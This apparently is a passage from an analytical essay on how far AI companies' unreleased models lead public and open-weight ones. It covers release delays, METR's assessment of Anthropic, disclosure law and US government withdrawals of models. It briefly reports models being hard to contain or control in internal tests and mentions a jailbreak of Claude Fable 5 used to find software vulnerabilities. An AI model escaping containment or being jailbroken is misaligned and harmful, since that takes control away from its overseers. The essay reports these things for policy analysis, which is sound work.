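| GPT-5 | By 10 July 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
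| OpenAI's olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | More than 40 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By 13 November 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 24 January 2026 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None planned | Never ended (42 days to partners) |
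| GPT-5.5 | By 2 April 2026 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 or later | 1 September 2026, as Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Probably by 15 July 2026 | Unknown | 14 August 2026 | None planned | Not over |

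A testing date shows that a usable version of a model existed by then, but the company may have had it for much longer. The evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 in three weeks, but OpenAI had announced the model almost four months before releasing it. METR's work alone would have shown only that the delay was at least three weeks. The 28 days for GPT-5 could understate the delay by just as much. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have used GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release, but the testing dates can't show for how long.

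The date of first internal use is better, but it still comes some time after the model first exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and calls a model that only the developer can access "unreleased". By these definitions, Mythos Preview was already unreleased while Anthropic was reviewing it, and became internally deployed on 24 February. The total lag starts when the capability exists, so strictly it should be measured from the start of the unreleased period.

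The table may also overstate the delay. Anthropic saves many versions of a model during training, and staff got an early one on 24 February. The scores it published in April were mostly for the final version. If the early version was noticeably worse, Anthropic didn't reach the published level until some time in March, so the delay for that level was shorter.

End-of-training dates have a similar problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released one version of that model in June 2024 and a better one under the same name in October. The delay was roughly two to five months if Amodei meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one. Initial training can also end long before a model is ready for customers, because it takes time to do the later rounds of training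 that turn the model into a useful assistant. Those rounds can also add a lot of capability.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, sets a maximum on how long the developer held it before release. Fable 5.1's cutoff is June 2026, so Anthropic can't have finished the model before then, and the delay before its release on 1 September was at most three months. Most developers publish a cutoff, so this maximum is easy to work out, but the actual delay could be much shorter because a model may be finished long after its cutoff.

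The most often quoted figure is for GPT-4. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing it. Later work usually restates this as six months of internal use, which is probably fair, but OpenAI's figure measures how long that work took and doesn't show when the model first existed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the release.

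Release dates also vary by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looks at models and features that arrived in Europe late or not at all, and finds that images, audio and live video seem to face more obstacles than text. The table lists the first public release anywhere, so customers in Europe may have waited longer.

### OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison reproduces the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model solved five of the six problems under the same rules as human contestants, with two exam sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*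 reported that this earned it 35 of 42 points and that the public would not get this level of reasoning any time soon.

OpenAI released GPT-5 less than three weeks later, but GPT-5 was not the olympiad model. A company's newest public model can therefore be worse at some tasks than a model it has not released, and the delay before GPT-5's release doesn't measure how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones.

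The end of the olympiad model's delay is hard to date. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that a "much better version" would come out in the following months, and that public releases now need a lot of polish. The model that took the exam may therefore never have come out in its original form. One could instead measure the delay up to the first public model that was equally good at mathematics, but that model is hard to identify because the 2025 problems were no longer a fair test once their solutions were online, and the olympiad sets new ones only once a year.

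### Delays that have not ended

A release delay can be measured only once the model is released, so a list of known delays leaves out models that are still being held. Suppose a company finishes a model every month, releases half of them after two months, and holds the other half for two years. At the end of the first year, every recorded delay would be two months, even though the true average is 13 months.

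This bias is worst for recent models. A delay that began in autumn 2022 would have ended before December 2026 even if it lasted three years, but one that began in July 2026 can appear on the list only if it lasted less than five months. Any list compiled today will therefore tend to show delays getting shorter, whether or not they are.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They count these patients as having survived at least that long instead of dropping them from the average. The same method would work for AI models, but it requires knowing when each unreleased model's holding period began, and companies seldom announce that.

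Anthropic's Model 2 is an exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the model on 14 August 2026, in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Staff use it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but never intends to release.

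So Model 2 will probably never have a release delay of its own. But the wait for its level of capability ends when any equally good model becomes public. Fable 5.1 beat Mythos 5 on most tests. If Fable 5.1 was also as good as Model 2, the public waited at least 48 days for that level of capability, from 15 July to 1 September.

Developers may have many unreleased models. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Some may have been variants of public models, but 52 is far more than xAI had released.

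The share of models that are never released may also grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would distil their biggest models into cheaper ones and sell only those, partly because rivals could copy a big model by training on its answers. Public release dates would then exist only for the smaller models.

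New laws could reduce the bias. California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further, with a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model. If those reports included dates, outsiders would know when each delay began before they knew how long it would last.

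### Weeks or months

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) is a common source for the claim that models spend months inside a company before release, but it gives no dates for this. It mentions that GPT-5 came out after extensive internal testing, but not how long the testing took. Its other main example is the olympiad model, which Delaney and Acharya expected to stay unreleased for months. That model had been announced only 40 days before they wrote, so the example was partly a prediction.

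A more careful report by Delaney, Maheshwari and others, published in April 2026, says developers use models internally for "weeks or months" before release, citing six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. They think the period has shortened since GPT-4, mainly because outside testers had only three weeks with GPT-5. They acknowledge in footnotes that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer, and that nobody outside the developers knows the exact period for many recent models.

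This compares all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 with one outside group's work on GPT-5. A fairer comparison would use the date outside testing began for both. According to dates collected by miclchen, outside testing began up to seven months before release for GPT-4, about two and a half months for GPT-4o, two weeks for o1-mini, four weeks for GPT-5 and three weeks for GPT-5.5. The time between the start of testing and release fell sharply between 2023 and late 2024, but there is no clear trend since then.

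Part of the fall could be because testers now get less notice. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop. These are signs of rushed outside testing, but Anthropic could have been using the model for months by then.

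Where there is decent evidence for when the delay began and ended, developers seem to hold models for months more often than weeks. GPT-4 took at least six months to reach the public, o3 took nearly four counting only from its announcement, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took at least two. The public waited between two and three and a half months for a model that matched Mythos Preview on most work. Fable 5.1 took at most three months and could have taken only weeks. But the sample is small and not random. OpenAI announced o3 early to attract safety researchers, and Anthropic published the date for Mythos Preview while explaining an unusual safety review. Companies have no such reason to publish dates for ordinary upgrades, which might well come out faster.

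A quick series of releases isn't good evidence of short delays either. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, but it was still keeping Mythos Preview from the public when it released Opus 4.7.

### Unreleased models at open-weight developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai must also have their models before they publish them. Epoch AI lists the models' release dates, but none of the three companies seems to have published dates of first internal use. Outsiders can see only the time between when a company offers a model as a service and when it publishes the weights. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days for Kimi K3, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. Neither figure includes the time before the model was announced.

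Some people suspect that Chinese companies have much better models than they have released. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said it was quite possible that they "have things privately that are really, really good". He gave no evidence, but the possibility is hard to rule out, because every reason to doubt what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal models also applies to DeepSeek's.

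These private models affect how to read the total lag, which compares an open-weight model on the day of its release with a closed model on the day it first existed. Call the time between the internal frontier reaching a level and an open-weight developer reaching it privately the *head start*, and the time for which that developer then keeps its model private the *holding time*. Then

total lag = head start + holding time,

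and, since the public lag is the total lag minus the release delay,

public lag = head start + holding time − release delay.

Epoch's stricter estimate of the public lag is six months. If closed companies hold their models for three months before release, the total lag is nine months. If the open-weight developer held its model for one month, the head start was eight months. If it held the model for three months, as the closed companies did, the head start was six months, the same as the public lag.

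If open and closed developers hold their models for the same length of time before release, the public lag is a good measure of who is better at building models, and the total lag overstates the closed companies' lead. For someone worried about misuse, the total lag is still the right measure, because a terrorist has no more access to a model DeepSeek keeps private than to one OpenAI keeps private.

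Keeping a model closed also doesn't make it better. Alibaba's closed models include Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API, and apparently Qwen 3.6 Max as well. A preview of Qwen 3.6 Max came out on 20 April 2026, the same day as the open-weight Kimi K2.6:

| Model | Weights public? | ECI | Epoch's interval | First closed model with a higher score | Lag |
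| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Apparently not | 150.16 | 147.01–159.05 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |

Alibaba's closed model did slightly worse than Moonshot's open one, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. Both scored far below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model that day, which scored 157.73. If secrecy were the main reason for the American companies' lead, Alibaba's model should have been closer to theirs than Moonshot's was. This is a single pair of models from one day, and newer ones have come out since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

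Companies' decisions about whether to publish their weights seem to matter more. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but on 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, with an ECI of 155.11. The first closed model to beat that score was Claude Opus 4.6, two months earlier. By the same rule, the best open-weight model on 8 April was eight months behind. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights that day, that decision alone would have cut the public lag from eight months to two.

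## Evidence from inside the companies

Release dates show how long companies held past models before releasing them, but not how good today's unreleased models are. To judge those, outsiders depend on people who have seen internal data. The best source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic gave METR much wider access than AI companies normally give anyone. The other sources are the companies' own reports, employees who talk to journalists, and results that companies credit to unreleased models.

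### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

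However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores. METR can run its own tests on public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to find that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. When METR published its assessment, no outsider had run similar tests on Anthropic's best unreleased model.

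Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work. METR criticised Anthropic's redactions even though it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future as a result, which is some reason to trust the rest of what it wrote.

### How far ahead Model 4 was

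METR's appendix lists four unreleased models, one from 2022. Anthropic finished training the other three in 2026, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4, the strongest. The scores below are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

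| Model | Status in early November 2026 | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted release | 172.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Public | 174.5 |
| Model 4 | Unreleased | 178.6 |

Model 4 scored 4.1 points higher than Opus 5.5. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 29 points a year, so that lead equals about 1.7 months of progress. At the slower rate of 15 points a year that held until October 2025, it would equal 3.3 months.

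The lead may be larger than this. METR found that three of the 15 benchmarks contained extremely hard or broken questions, and leaving them out raises Model 4's score by 1.1 points. If Opus 5.5's score stayed the same, the lead would be 2.2 months. Model 4 also got more than half the answers right on every benchmark, so the benchmarks are becoming too easy to measure it well. Anthropic's tests may not have shown everything Model 4 could do, even though it read an average of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task.

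However, this is a lead over Anthropic's own public models. If OpenAI or Google had a better public model than Opus 5.5, Model 4's lead over the public frontier was smaller. The comparison also describes late October, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Anthropic includes its own private tests in AECI, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Subtracting an open-weight model's ECI from the AECI score of 178.6 doesn't show how far behind the model is.

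A lead on a general index can also hide a bigger lead in a particular skill. In August, thezvi (the name under which Mowshowitz blogs) noted that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 did much better:

| Model | CoBench score |
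| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a wide range of general skills because it only wanted the model for internal work. If so, AECI is a poor guide to how much an internal model helps with research. But CoBench is probably quite noisy, since the older Mythos Preview outscored Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

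### Whether progress has doubled

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, roughly those with a clear goal and a checkable answer. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

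The public part of METR's case rests mainly on AECI, whose growth rose from 15 points a year to 29, a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In August, Anthropic had suggested that the recent rise might be a one-off step caused by new tools and new ways of testing. METR fitted both a lasting speed-up and a one-off step to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used each to predict the scores of Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. 新智元 reports that the lasting speed-up did better in 81% of the statistical samples, with an error of 1.9 points against 3.9 for the one-off step.

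Three of those four models were unreleased, so outsiders could not have run the same check. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged underlying rate of progress. Outsiders who follow only public models could therefore miss an acceleration for months, even if their measurements are accurate.

The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.4 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic as well.

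METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, because compute growth has slowed since October 2025. AI can't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

These figures allow a rough comparison with AI 2027. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The scenario's formula converts that to an AI R&D progress multiplier of 2.6. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, has a multiplier of 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on this estimate Anthropic was slightly ahead of it.

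The acceleration also means that a lag of the same length is a larger gap in capability. A model 12 months behind Anthropic's internal frontier would be 15 AECI points behind at the old rate and 29 at the new one, or 21 if progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

### How much faster the researchers are

To double overall progress, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out by how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, so her calculation uses only public information:

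1. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's figure is uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
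3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labour speed-up needed to keep going is perhaps 10 times.

In informal surveys and a Slack poll, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in spring 2025, about 5 with Mythos 5 in June 2026, and about 12 with internal models in October.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is only limited evidence. Cotra says that substantially higher or lower values are plausible, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. One researcher METR interviewed estimated only a threefold speed-up. Another had cut the time from an idea to a finished experiment by 80% and was now held back by ideas and compute, not by writing code.

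Still, the self-reports suggest why access to internal models could help a leading company stay ahead. The reported speed-up has grown about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, researchers whose best AI is six months older than Anthropic's would get only about half the speed-up.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors go faster.

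The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and a table forecasting the scores of Anthropic's next models. The table would be especially useful for judging how long the public and open-weight developers will take to catch up, because it shows how far Anthropic expects to get in the meantime.

So the central estimate depends more than is ideal on METR's judgment, though that judgment deserves a fair amount of weight because METR's staff saw the full evidence. Even so, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

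### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements in August with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

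The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

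This is a rare case where someone could compare a company's public statement about its internal progress with its private one. The public statement gave a more reassuring impression, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter much by itself. Other companies' public statements might also be more reassuring than their private ones, and usually nobody can check.

An earlier review shows why unreleased models are especially hard to judge. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. This second kind of evidence builds up only once many people are using a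 model, so Model 2 will never have it if Anthropic keeps to its plan. Axios reported that Anthropic said in August it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on their own research

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

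OpenAI has full access to its own data, but it also chooses what to publish and has a commercial interest in looking advanced. In September it had announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The 46% describes the agents OpenAI's researchers were using. It doesn't compare an unreleased model with a public one, so it doesn't measure an internal lead. Much of the work may have run on models that customers could also buy. OpenAI valued the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and a model that isn't for sale normally has no list price.

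Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Argon belongs to the Gemini 4 family that Google offers to the public, so its score is weak evidence about any models the company might be holding back.

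A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to disagree. In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if most of the help came after the October report, or if AI helped a lot but only enough to make up for research getting harder. Otherwise the October report seems more reliable, because it was based on measurements and the interview gave only a general impression.

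These reports use different measures, so they don't establish that Anthropic is accelerating more than OpenAI or Google. METR compared benchmark scores over time, OpenAI counted completed tasks, and Google used its own index. Only METR's assessment came from outside the company being assessed.

### What employees say

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

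OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Six days later, it announced a delay to its next training run. Both responses are about how the companies will handle powerful models, so they don't help much in estimating the size of the lead.

Employees who use an unreleased model know things about it that METR couldn't learn from benchmark scores. But "far more powerful" is vague, and readers can't tell which internal and public models the employees were comparing. Staff who are frightened by a model may also be more likely to talk to a journalist than staff who find it slightly better than the last one.

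The Axios report is hard to reconcile with a lead of 1.7 months, unless a lead of that size counts as "far more". The companies may have finished better models since October, or AECI may miss much of the improvement because Model 4 scores near the maximum on its tests. OpenAI's best internal model could also have been further ahead than Anthropic's, but it has no published score comparable to Model 4's. The report is decent evidence that the companies had better models than the public did in late November, but not that the gap was many months long.

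In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave nearly the opposite account, saying that the models in the labs were not that far ahead of what the public could use. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, probably after working on it for some months. Murati knew what OpenAI had, but was speaking for the company and gave no figure. The remark may well have been fair at the time, but it can't be used to judge the unreleased models of 2026, which didn't exist then.

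### A theorem from an unreleased model

Some results from unreleased models are public. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solved the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

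According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic that the proof is correct, so this is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score that only the company can reproduce.

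The proof shows that by 2 December Anthropic had a model that could solve this problem. Calculating that model's lead over public models in months would also require knowing when each could first solve it. The paper's date gives only the latest possible date for Anthropic's model. The date for public models is hard to establish now that the solution is online, because a public model that produced the proof might be reproducing the published solution.

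Compute is another complication. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That figure is loose, but it means a public model might have found the same argument if it had been run with as much compute. A single success also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve. The proof could come from a model a year ahead of the public frontier, or from one a month ahead that used a very large amount of compute.

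### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on what developers must disclose about frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments.

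The public can't see those summaries because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. SB 53 also doesn't require the summaries to include benchmark scores or the date staff first used a model. An official who read every summary might know that a company was worried about an unreleased model but not how far ahead the model was.

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose more information when it deploys a new frontier model, including a public report with the model's release date. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish this report. In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses the same distinction to avoid sharing Agent-2 and Agent-3 with the British government.

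Two other parts of SB 53 could reveal information about internal models in an emergency. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Neither provision covers an ordinary lead over public models by itself. Anthropic therefore went well beyond what the law requires when it published information about Model 2 in August and let METR publish information about Model 4 in November.

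Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors might then regularly get the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

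## What happens to the lag when a model is withdrawn or withheld

Disclosure laws affect what outsiders know about unreleased models. Governments can also change which models outsiders can use, and the US government did so twice in June 2026. In November, Anthropic voluntarily held back models. These decisions can change the measured lag even when open-weight models stay the same.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

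On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, but its other models stayed available.

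A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company objected that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the ability that prompted the order remained publicly available after Fable 5 was withdrawn, because GPT-5.5 was still on sale.

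Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The public therefore had Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 18.

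OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by contrast, had not yet been released to the public. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer the model only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argues that the two cases amount to a licensing system that nobody had formally created. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) takes a similar view, and explains that a June executive order called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release but disclaimed any licensing requirement. According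 to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Government testing could add up to a month to the release delay, or nothing if it runs alongside testing that companies would do anyway.

### Three answers for the same model

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was out by 17 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. On 24 June Axios reported that GLM-5.2 ranked second only to Fable 5 for web development on Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. This made GLM-5.2 the highest-ranked model that people could use for that work.

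The lag for web development then depends on which closed models one counts:

- Among models available on the day, nothing was better than GLM-5.2, so the lag was zero.
- Among all models ever released, Fable 5 was better, and Anthropic had released it on 9 June.
- Among all models known to exist, Claude Mythos Preview was probably better too, and Anthropic's staff had been using it since 24 February.

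The table shows the three lags on different days, assuming that no other model overtook GLM-5.2 in the meantime:

| Comparison | 24 June | 30 June | 1 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model available that day | 0 days | 0 days | 22 days |
| Best model ever released | 15 days | 21 days | 22 days |
| Best model known to exist | 120 days | 126 days | 127 days |

On 1 July the lag behind available models rose from zero to 22 days, although GLM-5.2 hadn't changed. The earlier lag of zero was useful to a web developer choosing a model, but it wasn't evidence that Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic.

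The last row is the least certain because Mythos Preview had no public Arena score to compare with GLM-5.2's and may not have been better at building websites in February. If we count only Fable 5, the lag behind models known to exist was probably closer to a month on 24 June. Anthropic said in its statement that the company, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the model must have existed for at least those weeks.

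Web development was also unusual because Fable 5 was the only closed model ahead. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 whether or not one counted Fable 5, because OpenAI's models were still available.

The withdrawal reduced the capability gap on that index. Fable 5 scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2, and the best model still available was closer to GLM-5.2. Removing the top model narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best available one, unless another model is equally good. It reduces the lag to zero only if no other model is ahead of the open-weight models.

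Epoch AI's estimates use first release dates, so a withdrawal doesn't change them. The same is true of yaroslavvb's estimates, which on 17 June still listed Fable 5 as the closed frontier even though nobody could use it.

Continuing to count withdrawn models seems right for measuring how quickly open-weight developers follow, because counting only available models would make the lag depend on routine retirements as well as government orders. If companies had retired every closed model older than GPT-5.5 by mid-June, GLM-5.2's lag on the Artificial Analysis index would have fallen from 3.4 months to under two.

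But first release dates can also mislead. If the government had never let Fable 5 return, its level of capability would still count as public from 9 June, even though it had been available for only three days. Ordinary customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 between 26 and 30 June. Yet if GPT-5.6 was no better than Fable 5, restricting it added nothing to the measured release delay, because that level of capability had already been public.

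### Other effects of the June restrictions

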